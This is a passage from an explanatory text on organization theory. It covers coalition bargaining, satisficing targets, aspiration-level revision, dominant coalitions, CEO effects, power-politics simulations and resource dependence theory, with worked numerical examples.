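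The departments can make the trade safer by putting both projects into one budget and voting on it as a whole. Sales then cannot get its showrooms approved and later vote down the assembly line. A budget therefore stabilizes a coalition by protecting such trades, as well as by adding detail.

A stable trade may not be good for the company. In the example, the three departments together gain 2 if both projects go ahead. Suppose instead that research lost 4 from each project, perhaps because it had to abandon a promising new product. Production and sales would still each gain 3, so they would make the same trade. But research would lose 8, leaving the three departments together 2 worse off than if neither project had gone ahead.

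## How bargains become minimum targets

The promises that members win from one another have to reach the people who run the factories and visit the customers. They usually arrive as numbers, such as the appliance company's twelve models and €10 million in debt repayments. Most are minimums. The bank, for example, insists on €10 million but would be happy with more.

Simon had described this way of choosing some years earlier, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He gave each option a list of payoffs, one for each member of a group. If Vᵢ is what the option brings to member i, and kᵢ is the least that member i finds satisfactory, the group accepts any option for which

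Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i.

A group that chooses this way never has to decide how many jobs are worth a million euros of profit, which its members may be unable to agree on.

### What a diet has in common with a firm

Simon went further in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964). He argued that a decision in an organization has to satisfy a set of constraints, and that the organization's goal is best understood as the whole set. People tend to call one constraint the objective. Simon thought they do so because it matters most to the decision maker personally, or because she uses it to think up options and the others only to check them.

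The diet problem, a standard exercise in linear programming, illustrates what he meant. Linear programming is a branch of mathematics for finding the best plan when costs and results rise in proportion to quantities. As NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* explains, the objective is to find the cheapest set of foods, and the constraints are a person's daily nutritional requirements, which those foods must meet.

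Suppose Maria eats only lentils and rice. A portion of either contains 200 kilocalories. A portion of lentils has 20 grams of protein and costs €0.50, while a portion of rice has 5 grams and costs €0.20. She needs at least 2,000 kilocalories and 80 grams of protein a day. Her cheapest diet is two portions of lentils and eight of rice, which costs €2.60 a day.

Maria might instead have a budget of €2.60 and want as much protein as she can get, as long as she also gets her 2,000 kilocalories. Or she might want as much energy as possible from the same budget, as long as she gets her 80 grams of protein. All three problems have the same solution.

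| What Maria is trying to do | Lentils and rice at first | After lentils fall to €0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Spend as little as possible | 2 and 8 | 2 and 8, for €2.40 |
| Get the most protein for €2.60 | 2 and 8 | 3 and 7, with 95 g of protein |
| Get the most energy for €2.60 | 2 and 8 | 1.5 and 10, with 2,300 kcal |

Maria's first shopping basket is the same in all three cases. Judging by that basket alone, which requirement we call the objective is a matter of description. But when lentils get cheaper, she buys different things in each case, because the objective is the requirement that benefits when there is something to spare.

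The same test works for firms. A company that maximizes profit while keeping at least 100 jobs may look just like one that maximizes jobs while earning a profit of at least 8. If energy prices then fall, the first company earns more for its shareholders, while the second hires more people.

Simon's 1955 model removes even this difference. Suppose Maria only wants to spend no more than €3. Cost is then another limit, like protein and energy, and she has no objective. Two portions of lentils with eight of rice meet all three limits, and so do three with seven, which cost €2.90 at the original prices. The problem doesn't determine which she should eat. It also doesn't require the food to taste good, so the "optimal" menu may be unpalatable, according to the NEOS Guide. Likewise, a firm's targets protect only what somebody has bargained for.

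### Five goals and a rule for revising them

Cyert and March thought that five goals were enough to describe most of a firm's decisions about prices, output and sales. The production goal is to make enough output without big swings, and production managers and workers favour it because swings mean overtime in one month and layoffs in another. The inventory goal is to keep enough finished goods in stock, which pleases sales staff and customers who don't want to wait. The sales department and others whose jobs depend on sales care about the sales goal. Sales managers and senior executives who watch the company's rivals care about the market share goal. The profit goal matters to shareholders, lenders and any department that hopes for a bigger budget next year.

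Cyert and March assumed that managers set an aspiration level, or a result that counts as good enough, for each goal and mostly deal with the goals one at a time.

They also proposed a rule for how an aspiration level changes from one year to the next:

new target = a₁ × old target + a₂ × own result + a₃ × peers' result,

where the three weights add up to 1. Suppose a firm aimed for a profit of 10 and earned 6, while similar firms earned 8. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its new target is 5 + 1.8 + 1.6 = 8.4.

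If the firm keeps earning 6 and its peers keep earning 8, the target falls to 7.6 the next year, then to 7.2, and eventually settles at 6.8. The firm therefore never reaches its target, and its managers always have a reason to look for improvements. If they gave their peers no weight, the target would drift down to 6, and they would end up content with a result that once disappointed them. If the peers earned only 4, the target would settle at 5.2, which the firm would beat every year. A chief executive who wants targets that are easy to meet therefore has a reason to compare her company with weak ones.

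The rule makes targets rise as fast as they fall. Simon also expected aspirations to rise when people find satisfactory options easily and to fall when they don't, but he thought the two adjustments were probably unequal. He added that people, especially persistent ones, can respond to failure by considering more options instead of lowering their standards.

Greve (2003), a book that includes a study of Japanese shipbuilders, suggests that firms quickly cut back on change when they perform well but only slowly increase it when they perform badly. If so, a firm can miss a target for quite a while before its managers try anything very different.

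The rule seems better suited to profit and sales than to binding promises. Suppose a union has a written guarantee of 100 jobs, the company keeps only 80, and its peers keep 100. The rule gives a new target of 94, but the union is very unlikely to let its guarantee be averaged down.

A target is also different from the minimum a member will accept before leaving. Shareholders who would put up with a profit of 12 may still expect 15. If the company earns 13, they will complain and the managers will look for improvements, but no shareholder has to sell.

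### Choosing among five plans

Consider a firm that must earn a profit of at least 8, hold at least 20% of its market and keep at least 100 jobs. Its managers have five plans to choose from.

| Plan | Profit | Market share (%) | Jobs | Meets every target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 18 | 110 | No |
| B | 9 | 21 | 105 | Yes |
| C | 8 | 24 | 130 | Yes |
| D | 10 | 22 | 101 | Yes |
| E | 8 | 20 | 100 | Yes |

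A profit maximizer would choose A, but these managers reject it because its market share is too low. The other four plans meet every minimum target. Managers who satisfice take the first plan that does so, and Simon admitted that there was often no theory to predict the order in which people consider their options. These managers would adopt B if they went through the plans alphabetically, or E if a consultant proposed it before they started.

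E is a poor choice because B and D are better on all three goals, and C is better on market share and jobs and no worse on profit. If the members care only about these results, moving from E to any of the three would be a Pareto improvement. Even a committee where every member had a veto could agree to the move once someone proposed it, but managers who have met every target may never look for B.

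A firm that stays with E can still have a consistent objective, although an odd one. Suppose we give a score of 1 to every plan that meets all the targets and 0 to every plan that doesn't. B, C, D and E then tie for first place, so the firm that picks E is maximizing this score. But the workers would presumably rather have 105 jobs than 100, and the shareholders would rather have a profit of 9 than 8. A score that goes up whenever a plan does better on every goal must rank B above E, so managers who knew about B and still chose E could not be maximizing any score of that kind. If they had never heard of B, they might have been, since they could choose only among the plans they knew about.

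The targets can also change with experience, so the firm's choices depend on its history. Suppose two identical firms start with the targets above, and their peers have a profit of 8, a market share of 20% and 100 jobs. One happens to find plan C first, and the other finds D. After a year, each firm revises its targets by Cyert and March's rule, with the same weights as before.

| | Profit | Market share (%) | Jobs |
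|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' targets at the start | 8 | 20 | 100 |
| New targets after a year with C | 8 | 21.2 | 109 |
| New targets after a year with D | 8.6 | 20.6 | 100.3 |

A year earlier, both firms would have accepted either plan. Now the firm that chose C would reject D because D provides too few jobs, and the firm that chose D would reject C because C earns too little.

No fixed ranking of the plans can put C above D for one firm and D above C for the other, but incomplete preferences could explain what both firms do. D earns more, while C has a larger market share and more jobs. The firms may never have decided how much profit they would give up for market share and jobs, so each keeps the plan it has. Incomplete preferences of this kind can't justify staying with E, though, because B is better by every standard the firms have.

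### Evidence from insurers and airlines

Researchers can seldom see the plans that managers failed to consider, but they can more easily observe what a firm does when it falls short of one target, and whether its response depends on how it is doing on another.

Greve (2008), in *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, studied general insurers, which cover things like homes and cars. He proposed that managers compare their company's size with that of others to set a target size, or aspiration level. Insurers below this level grew more, especially when they were meeting their performance goals, as we would expect if managers turn to size once profits are satisfactory. But profitable insurers can also better afford to grow, and small companies may grow faster than large ones whatever their managers are aiming for.

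Gaba and Greve describe a different finding among airlines in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*. They combined fleet data with accident records from airlines around the world, and looked at accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. After such an accident, an airline can replace aircraft with models with better reputations, but it usually has to sell at a discount and buy at a premium. One might therefore expect profitable airlines to replace aircraft more often.

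Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after an accident, compared with 29% for those with high profits. Among airlines with below-average safety records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell aircraft than the more profitable ones. Unprofitable airlines were also more inclined to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was at its worst.

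Gaba and Greve argue that managers give priority to the goal that seems more important for survival. A prosperous airline can probably survive a scandal, but a struggling one may not. So the airlines reacted most strongly to accidents when their profits were unsatisfactory, whereas the insurers paid most attention to size when their profits were satisfactory. This counts against the idea that managers always deal with profit first and turn to other goals only once profits are satisfactory.

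An airline that simply maximized its chance of survival would also react more strongly to an accident when it was short of money, so that reaction doesn't show that airlines lack a single objective.

Fear for survival may also explain why researchers disagree about what firms do when they fall short. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, a study of shipbuilders, describe two opposing predictions. The behavioural theory of the firm and prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat gains and losses, predict that managers take more risks when performance falls below their aspirations. Other researchers predict that they take fewer. Each prediction could be right about different managers, since one who thinks she can close the gap may risk building a new factory, while one who fears bankruptcy may not.

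Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied accidents at all large US commercial airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015), accidents were most frequent when airlines were around their profit targets and less frequent when they were far below or above them. Madsen's explanation, in The Daily Universe's *BYU study finds link between airline profitability and risk* (2012), is that people who might just miss a financial target tend to take a few more risks or act less carefully. He stresses that flying in the United States is extremely safe and that the effects, though statistically meaningful, were very small.

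Madsen's results are small, but they are more direct evidence that targets matter. If managers traded safety against profit at a fixed rate, they would have no special reason to save on safety near a target. But the target may be the executives' rather than the coalition's. If executives get a bonus for reaching it, they have a private reason to save on safety, whether or not the other members of the coalition care about that number.

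This still falls short of testing Cyert and March's five goals. Hu (2012) noted in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals* that studies of how firms divide their attention had covered at most two goals. With only two, it is hard to tell whether managers hold a whole set of minimums or just treat one goal as a condition for pursuing the other.

### Jensen's objection

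The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that giving managers several objectives amounts to giving them none. He reasoned that nobody can maximize two things at once unless both rank the options the same way, as profit in euros and profit in dollars do. If the owners tell a manager to maximize profit, market share and growth, she has "no way to make a reasoned decision" (quoted in Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009, *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*).

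Of the five plans, A has the highest profit, while C has the largest market share and the most jobs, so a manager who must maximize all three can't do it. Occasionally one plan is best on everything, but she can't count on that. Jensen wanted managers to maximize the firm's long-run market value, and to look after workers and customers as far as doing so raises that value.

Jensen's objection is weaker under Simon's model, because a manager can meet several minimums even though she can't maximize several quantities. The targets give her a clear reason to reject A but no reason to prefer B to E, so Jensen is right about the plans that meet every target. The owners could also tell her to earn as much profit as possible once she has met the other targets, and she would then choose D. But this gives her a single objective after all, and the other members may not agree that whatever is left over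 should go to profit.

The members could also combine all the goals into one score, as the workers and owners did when they counted each job as worth €20,000 of profit, and Jensen's logic allows this. But Simon thought that people generally don't have weights for comparing different kinds of payoff, and workers and shareholders who do have them will probably disagree about what they should be. Using market value as the score avoids that disagreement because prices replace the members' own weights, but it leaves out things that members such as Lower Saxony want. In firms with a social mission, even the founders may want such things.

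In practice, firms have many goals. Ethiraj and Levinthal quote a 2002 account by Marshall Meyer in which firms commonly have fifty to sixty top-level performance measures. To find out whether such firms are bound to be confused, Ethiraj and Levinthal ran computer simulations of organizations whose members pursue several weakly related goals and can't trade one off against another.

When the simulated organizations had many goals, their members could no longer find changes that improved performance across all the goals, so they stayed with what they had. The problem got worse when one person's decisions affected another's results.

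Some simple arithmetic, which is mine rather than part of their model, makes the freeze less surprising. 

Suppose each possible change has an even chance of helping or hurting any given goal, independently of its effect on the other goals. With one goal, half of all changes are improvements. With five goals, one change in 32 helps them all, and with ten goals, one in 1,024 does.

Ethiraj and Levinthal found three ways to avoid getting stuck. Managers can pursue a single goal and ignore the rest, give each department a different goal, or concentrate on one goal now and another later. All three improved the simulated organizations' performance, even across the full set of goals. So Jensen seems to be right that people get stuck when they have to improve everything at once, but a firm may manage with many goals if each person has only a few to think about. The simulations can't show how often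 real managers are unable to make trade-offs, because Ethiraj and Levinthal assumed that managers can't make them.

Eling, Jia and Schaper's study of real insurers also gives some support to setting priorities. Among companies that wanted growth, profitability and safety, those that initially put profitability ahead of growth were more likely to achieve profitable growth. The order of priorities may not be the cause, though, because well-run companies may find it easier to be profitable early on.

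Minimum targets can also keep a firm from getting stuck with its current plan, if they are below what the firm already achieves. A firm with plan B has 105 jobs and a target of 100, so it can switch to D, which has 101 jobs and earns more. If its managers refused any change that made even one goal worse, they would have to stay with B. But targets can rise enough to rule out the switch. After a year with B, the revision rule raises the jobs target to 101.5 if the firm's peers still have 100 jobs, and D no longer meets it.

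Jensen also worried that managers with several objectives are hard to hold to account, because they can excuse failure on one by pointing to success on another. Minimum targets make that excuse harder to use, because managers have to meet all of them. But plan E meets every target, so critics of managers who choose it have to know that B was possible, and often only the managers would know that.

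## Which members get to set the goals

In the example of the five plans, B, C, D and E all met every target, but C provided 130 jobs and E only 100. Whoever picks the plan therefore has a good deal of influence over the firm's goals, even if every other member gets the minimum it bargained for. Organization theorists use the term "dominant coalition" for the members who together have enough power to decide policy at a given time.

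James Thompson, an American sociologist, used the term "dominant coalition" in *Organizations in Action* (1967). He equated an organization's goals with what its dominant coalition intends it to do, such as make certain products or serve certain customers. The dominant coalition leaves out many of the members Cyert and March included in their coalition. The appliance company's bank, for example, belongs to the coalition but may have no say in how many models the company sells.

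John Child, a British organization theorist, took up the idea in a 1972 article. Many researchers then believed that an organization's size, technology and market largely determine which structure will work. If so, it hardly matters who is in charge, because any competent managers would build much the same organization. Child thought powerful people have more freedom than this. Astley and Van de Ven (1983) write in *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory* that, in Child's view, powerful people may design a structure more for political than for technical reasons. Astley and Van de Ven place Thompson among the theorists Child's approach opposed, so people who agree that firms have a dominant coalition can still disagree about how much it can choose.

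### Power from handling uncertainty

The heads of production, sales and maintenance may have the same rank on an organization chart, but one of them usually has more influence than the others. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, sought to explain this by the division of labour, which makes departments depend on one another. In their theory, a department gains power if it copes with uncertainty, if nobody else can easily do its work, and if that work is central to what other departments do.

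Suppose the appliance company's enamelling line breaks down without warning. Only the maintenance team can repair it in an hour, and the factory stops until they do. The team meets all the conditions. The payroll office is also central, since everyone would notice if wages stopped, but an outside firm could take over its work. The laboratory that tests new coatings does uncertain work that is hard to replace, but no other department needs its results this year. According to the theory, the maintenance team therefore has the most power. In a passage quoted in KBManage's *Strategic Contingency*, the researchers gave a similar example of an engineering unit that has power because it quickly repairs breakdowns that interfere with other work.

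A department gains power by reducing uncertainty for others, not merely by facing it. A sales department that secures orders six months ahead lets production plan, so production will want to keep it happy. A sales department that is as surprised by demand as everyone else gains no such power. A department can lose power by solving its problem for good. If the maintenance team writes a clear repair manual, the team becomes easier to replace, so it has a reason not to write one.

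Hickson's *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, a short recollection from 1989, traces the theory to a textbook footnote about the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who had suggested that power goes to those who control areas of uncertainty. Hickson and four colleagues tested their version in small breweries and then in packaging factories, because these all had the same easily understood departments. He reports clear results, and he thinks their paper became popular because it put something intuitively obvious into a usable form.

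Later evidence is more mixed. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, Saunders (1990) studied 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified theory, in which a unit's control over what other units need affects how much power it gains from the other conditions.

The sociologist Stewart Clegg argued in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that the theory neglects how power works, a criticism Child had already made of similar theories. In the appliance company, for example, which uncertainties matter depends on the strategy the directors choose. If the company competes on price, a stopped production line is a disaster and the maintenance team is powerful. If the directors decide to compete on new designs, the laboratory becomes central. The theory can explain who has power under a given strategy, but powerful people also choose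 the strategy.

### What executives notice

Knowing who has power doesn't tell us what they will do with it. In 1984, Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason argued that an organization's choices reflect the experience and values of its top managers, an idea they called upper echelons theory. No executive can take in everything that happens to a large company. She pays attention to some areas, notices part of what is there, and interprets it based on what she already knows and cares about.

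Suppose dishwasher sales fall by 10%. A chief executive who used to be an engineer may blame an ageing design, while a former sales manager may blame a shortage of retailers. Each proposes what she thinks is best for the company. Unlike the union and the bank, which each defend their own share, these two could disagree about policy even if neither had anything personal to gain.

Values and perceptions are hard to measure, so researchers usually rely on facts they can look up, such as age, education and career. In *Dominant coalitions directing acquisitions*, Zhang and Greve (2019) expect careers to matter because executives tend to repeat familiar actions, sort new problems into familiar categories, and feel more confident judging the results of things they have done before.

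### Managers who change firms

A cautious firm may simply hire cautious executives, so finding the two together doesn't show that the executives made the firm cautious. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, partly addressed this problem by following top managers from one firm to another.

Suppose firm A normally invests 10% of its assets a year and firm B 6%. Under a manager called Keller, A invests 13%. She then moves to B, which invests 9% under her. Both firms invest three percentage points more than usual when she manages them, and a statistician would call this difference her fixed effect. Bertrand and Schoar found that such effects explain a significant part of the differences in firms' investment, financial and organizational practices. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (2020), Schoar, Yeung and Zuo later found them in firms' exposure to market-wide risks.

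Some of the differences fit upper echelons theory well. *Managing With Style* finds that executives from earlier birth cohorts appear more conservative on average, and that those with an MBA seem to follow more aggressive strategies. But ambitious people may be more likely to get an MBA, so the degree may not be the cause of the more aggressive strategies.

A bigger difficulty is that the figures would look the same whether Keller or the board set the goal of expanding. Firm B's board may have already decided to expand, and hired Keller to carry out that policy because it had seen her expand firm A.

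### How much of performance is luck

Researchers have also studied how much of the variation in firms' performance is due to their chief executives. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) trace this work to a 1972 study by Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor. Researchers typically take 15 to 20 years of data on many firms and divide the variation in performance among the year, the industry, the firm and the chief executive, whose share is called the "CEO effect".

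Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that much of this share could be luck. Suppose chief executives make no difference, each firm's yearly result is a roll of a die, and every chief executive stays for five years. Some will still have better averages than others, because five rolls aren't enough for luck to cancel out. The variance of a five-roll average is one fifth that of a single roll. A researcher who credits each chief executive with her average will therefore attribute about 20% of the variation to chief executives, even though they had no effect.

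According to Carrier Management (2015), Fitza used data on the 1,500 largest US firms from 1993 to 2012 and concluded that most of the performance usually credited to chief executives might be due to chance. Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied that his statistical method was at fault. Using multilevel modelling, which accounts for chance differences in averages over a few years, they found a CEO effect of about 22% in real data and 0.1% in simulated data.

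Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter*, said that this reply, which seems strong, depended on unrealistic assumptions about chance. Real luck can persist from year to year, whereas in the die example each year's luck is independent of the last. A chief executive who happens to arrive at the start of a five-year housing boom will sell a lot of dishwashers throughout her tenure, and a statistical model may easily attribute those sales to her talent instead of the boom.

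Other executives also seem to matter. *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance* (Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, 2019) compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other top managers between 2004 and 2017. It found that the other managers had important effects, though smaller than the chief executive's. This favours the idea of a dominant group over that of a single ruler.

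Performance is an indirect measure of who sets the goals. A new chief executive might close a laboratory and use the savings to keep a factory open. Profit could stay the same even though the firm's priorities had changed.

### Chinese boards and the companies they bought

Zhang and Greve studied firms' choices instead of their performance, and tried to identify the groups behind those choices. They examined acquisitions by listed Chinese firms from 2000 to 2012, when many boards included both directors with state experience and directors with market experience. They counted directors as having state experience if they had worked for a state agency or a state-owned bank, and as having market experience if they owned shares in the company or had studied or worked in an English-speaking Western country.

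The firms made 31,442 acquisitions. About 37% were internal, between firms with a shared owner. In another 12%, the state picked the buyer and the target. The remaining 50% were market acquisitions, which the buying firm initiated itself. Zhang and Greve expected directors with state experience to avoid market acquisitions, because those directors knew less about finding targets and judging the risks.

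Earlier researchers had mostly counted the members of each group. Zhang and Greve also counted potential allies, as Cyert and March's theory suggests. On a board with four directors with state experience, three with market experience and two who are uncommitted, the state group needs one ally for a majority and the market group needs both. Their main measure also gave more weight to directors with two kinds of state experience and to older directors, who they assumed had higher status.

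The results broadly support them when firms were doing well. If the potential state coalition was weak, the probability that an acquisition was a market one rose from 50% to 75% as the firm outperformed its own past, but fell from 50% to 34% as it outperformed its industry. Zhang and Greve argue that this is because improvement makes a board confident, while being ahead of competitors makes it cautious. Boards with a strong potential state coalition hardly reacted to either. When firms were doing badly, the composition of the board made no clear difference once Zhang and Greve controlled for year-to-year changes.

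Zhang and Greve also predicted that boards with a strong state coalition would respond to performance by borrowing more from state banks, but this was wrong. Instead, boards with little state experience changed their behaviour, avoiding state banks as performance improved. Zhang and Greve suggest that directors with state experience care less about return on assets, the study's measure of performance. If so, the dominant coalition influences which targets a firm reacts to as well as how it reacts.

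Zhang and Greve inferred the coalitions from directors' CVs rather than observing them, which is an important weakness of the study. The state also chose the directors of the firms it controlled, and could have pushed for particular acquisitions without going through the board. Zhang and Greve accounted for the size of the state's shareholding, which helps, but a government can have influence that isn't reflected in its shareholding. An earlier paper, *Institutional Logics and Power Sources* (Greve and Zhang, 2017), treated ownership and decision making inside the firm as separate sources of influence over acquisitions.

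### How power lasts and how it moves

A dominant coalition can use its position to stay dominant. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik pointed out in 1978 that the people in charge write the procedures and design the information systems. If the sales department decides which figures the board sees every month, it will probably choose sales figures. Pfeffer and Salancik suggested measuring how entrenched a group is by how large a problem has to become before the organization responds.

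William Ocasio thought such entrenchment was only temporary. In a 1994 study of how US industrial corporations replaced their chief executives between 1960 and 1990, he described power as circulating among contestants, with stable periods only interrupting the struggle. He thought economic trouble was especially likely to set off a contest. Ocasio and Hyosun Kim later studied which departments the new chief executives of large manufacturers had come from, and argued in 1999 that the balance between entrenchment and change depends on the firm's circumstances.

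*Bringing Politics Back In* (Levinthal and Pham, 2024) uses a computer simulation that contains both tendencies to examine whether a firm adapts faster or slower under power struggles than under a leader who tries to do what is best for everyone.

### A firm with three divisions

The simulated firm has three divisions, each with its own market. Its strategy consists of two choices, each with two options. The firm chooses a common policy, such as which core technology to use, and a way to judge performance, such as by growth or by profit. A division in a young market looks good if judged by growth and bad if judged by profit.

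Each division also makes seven yes-or-no choices of its own, and the common policy affects how well these work. The results are random numbers whose range depends on δ, a parameter for goal conflict. Each result lies between δ/2 and 1 under the performance measure that suits the division, and between 0 and 1 − δ/2 under the other. If δ is 0, the two ranges are the same and the divisions have no systematic reason to disagree about the measure. If δ is 1, a division's best possible result under the measure that doesn't suit it is no better than its worst under the one that does.

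Let fᵢ be the average result of division i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sᵢ the size of its market. Its performance is πᵢ = fᵢ × sᵢ, and its power is its share of the total:

wᵢ = πᵢ / (π₁ + π₂ + π₃).

In every period, each division tries changing one of its seven choices and keeps the change if it helps. The firm then reconsiders either the common policy or the performance measure. Under power politics, each division backs the option that would give it better results at that moment, and the side with more power wins. In the alternative version, a leader picks the option that gives the firm the higher total.

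When the markets stay the same size, the leader does better at every level of conflict. Under power politics with δ above 0.5, the performance measure the firm happened to start with became permanent about 85% of the time. The divisions that measure favoured looked successful, which gave them the power to keep it.

Levinthal and Pham then let one market, chosen at random, grow by 0.1 per period, from a size of 1 to a size of 21. Power politics now did better than the leader when conflict was low or moderate, but the leader did better again above a δ of about 0.5.

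In a simplified example, a firm makes motors, pumps and batteries, and the battery market is growing. The motor and pump divisions like the present strategy, but the battery division would prefer another. The figures are each division's results per unit of market size.

| Conflict | Division | Present strategy | Just after a switch | Once all have adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Motors and pumps, each | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
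| Moderate | Batteries | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| High | Motors and pumps, each | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| High | Batteries | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In both cases, the firm would gain from switching once the battery market is bigger than the other two combined, which happens in period 11.

With moderate conflict, the leader misses this. All three divisions have adjusted their own choices to the present strategy, so a switch would at first lower the performance of motors and pumps by 0.4 each and raise that of batteries by only 0.1 per unit of market size. The leader looks at the immediate total and waits until the battery market exceeds 8, in period 71. Under power politics, the battery division only has to outperform the other two combined. In period 17, its performance reaches 1.62 against their 1.6, and it forces the switch for its own benefit. The firm's total drops from 3.22 to 2.69, then rises to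 3.36 once all the divisions have adapted.

When conflict is high, the result reverses. The benefit to batteries is now so large that the leader sees it at once and switches strategy in period 11. But power depends on measured performance, and the battery division's is very poor under the present strategy. It can't outweigh the other two divisions until its market exceeds 9, in period 81.

The simulation shows the same pattern. With δ between 0 and 0.3, the leader changed strategy about 35 to 48 periods later than power politics did. With δ below 0.4, the discontented divisions had to account for more than 75% of the firm's total market before the leader acted, compared with 60–65% under power politics. The best point to change was 50%, so power politics also acted too late.

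Levinthal and Pham checked their explanation by removing the divisions' own choices, so that nobody could adapt to the existing strategy. The leader then usually switched at the right time and did better than power politics at every level of conflict. They also tried giving each division one vote, which worked much worse than either process once the markets changed, presumably because two small divisions could outvote one that had become enormous.

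The case for politics therefore holds only against a leader who compares nothing but immediate results. A leader who foresaw how the divisions would adapt would switch in period 11 in both examples. The model also excludes vote trading, which is much of what Cyert and March meant by bargaining. In the high-conflict example, once the battery market reaches 3, the battery division would gain 2.1 from a switch and the others would lose 1.4 in total. If the battery division could compensate them, it could get the switch without waiting for power.

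### Jumps in priorities

Under Cyert and March's rule for revising targets, a firm's goals change gradually, because each new target is an average of the old one and recent results. A new dominant coalition can change them abruptly. Suppose one group of managers wants to spend 20% of the investment budget on electric products and another wants to spend 60%. If the stronger group gets its way, spending rises from 20% to 60% when the second group's share of power rises from 49% to 51%. If the firm instead weighted each view by its group's power, the same shift would raise spending only from 39.6% to 40.4%.

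Levinthal and Pham use this to explain why some organizations seem to go through long quiet periods and then transform themselves. In their simulation, the markets change by the same small amount every period, and dissent builds up unnoticed until it is strong enough to cause a sudden change. That suddenness is partly built into the model, because each strategic choice has only two options and even the leader has to switch all at once. The changes around it are more informative. With δ at 0.4, more than 75% of changes in the dominant coalition concerned the performance measure, and only about 6% concerned the measure and the common policy together. Changing the measure could then alter the divisions' relative power enough to change the policy too, so an outsider who looked at the firm only once a year might think both had changed at once.

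## How outsiders who control resources shape goals

The battery division in the earlier example gained power because its customers bought more batteries. Those customers had no vote in the firm and may not have known that its divisions disagreed, yet their orders eventually changed its strategy. Pfeffer and Salancik developed a general theory of such influence in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). According to their resource dependence theory, outsiders have influence over what an organization does because they control things it needs, such as money, materials and information.

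Pfeffer and Salancik's theory builds on the idea of a coalition. They described a manager's task as "the management of the coalition to ensure continued support and survival of the organization" (quoted in Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, *More than a Metaphor*, 2013). They tried to explain why some suppliers, customers and other outside members get much more of what they want than others.

### Power as the other side's dependence

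Pfeffer and Salancik took their account of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom, since someone can dominate one person and give way to another. He treated power as a property of a relationship, and proposed that

A's power over B = B's dependence on A.

B depends more on A the more B wants what A can provide and the harder it is for B to get it elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome by making a demand.

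Suppose the appliance company buys all its motors from one supplier, and switching to another would cost €3 million in redesign and delays. The supplier can demand concessions worth up to about €3 million before the company would be better off switching. If the company redesigns its dishwashers to take a standard motor, switching might cost only €500,000, and the supplier would lose most of its power over the company.

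The supplier may also depend on the company. If losing the company's orders would cost the supplier €4 million, the company has the advantage at first, by €1 million. But even if they depended on each other equally, each would still have power, since it could get a great deal from the other. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, give the example of General Motors, which could not easily buy car bodies in volume elsewhere, and Fisher Body, which sold most of its output to General Motors.

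### When a need becomes a dependence

Pfeffer and Salancik named three conditions that make an organization dependent on an outsider who controls a resource. The resource is important to the organization, the outsider has discretion over who gets it and how they use it, and the organization has few alternatives.

Supplying an important resource gives an outsider little influence over a firm's goals unless the outsider can choose who gets it. The appliance company's factories would stop without electricity, and there may be only one local network. But if a regulator makes the network serve every customer at a published price, its managers can't threaten to cut off the company's power to make it drop a product, so they have almost no say in the company's policy. A retailer that sells 40% of the company's dishwashers has far more influence, because it could give the shelf space to another manufacturer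 tomorrow.

A cheap resource can also be important. A €2 valve may account for a tiny part of the company's spending, but if only one firm makes it and no dishwasher works without it, that firm can ask for a lot.

The company can't obey everyone it depends on, because the retailer wants more models and the bank wants less spending. Agreeing to the retailer's demand also makes it harder to satisfy the bank next year. As Wry and colleagues note, Pfeffer and Salancik agreed with Hickson and colleagues that power inside an organization goes to the people best able to deal with such demands.

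### What a dependent firm can do

The simplest response to a demand from an outsider who controls resources is to comply. If a retailer asks for delivery within two days, for example, its supplier might build a warehouse. The supplier remains just as dependent on the retailer, which can ask for something else next year.

Compliance can still change what the company's managers want. Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for the process in which the weaker party changes its values so that meeting the stronger party's demands hurts less. The managers who run the new warehouse will probably come to see fast delivery as part of what makes the company good. After a few years, they may defend it against the finance director without any pressure from the retailer.

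The other responses aim to reduce the dependence or make it safer. Davis and Cobb rank them by how much freedom they cost, and summarize the theory as advice to choose the least constraining one that works:

- **Find alternatives.** The company can use a second motor supplier or sell through more shops. It can also diversify into products that don't need the same supplier or customer.
- **Form an alliance.** The company and its supplier could develop a new motor together, which ties them to each other for a few years while they remain separate firms.
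- **Offer a board seat.** A banker who becomes a director has a stake in the company's survival, but also gets a voice in its decisions.
- **Merge.** The company can buy the motor supplier, which removes the outsider but commits a lot of money and is hard to reverse.

Firms also turn to governments. Davis and Cobb mention a large Michigan real estate firm that faced an unwanted takeover bid from out of state. The firm persuaded the Michigan legislature to pass a law that blocked the takeover.

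A merger may upset other outsiders. *Resource Dependence Dynamics* found that when advertising agencies merged, their shared exchange partners reacted. The study had predicted that these partners would withdraw, depending on their alternatives and their history with the agencies. An organization that merges to reduce its dependence on one outsider may therefore weaken its position with another.

### How outside money becomes inside power

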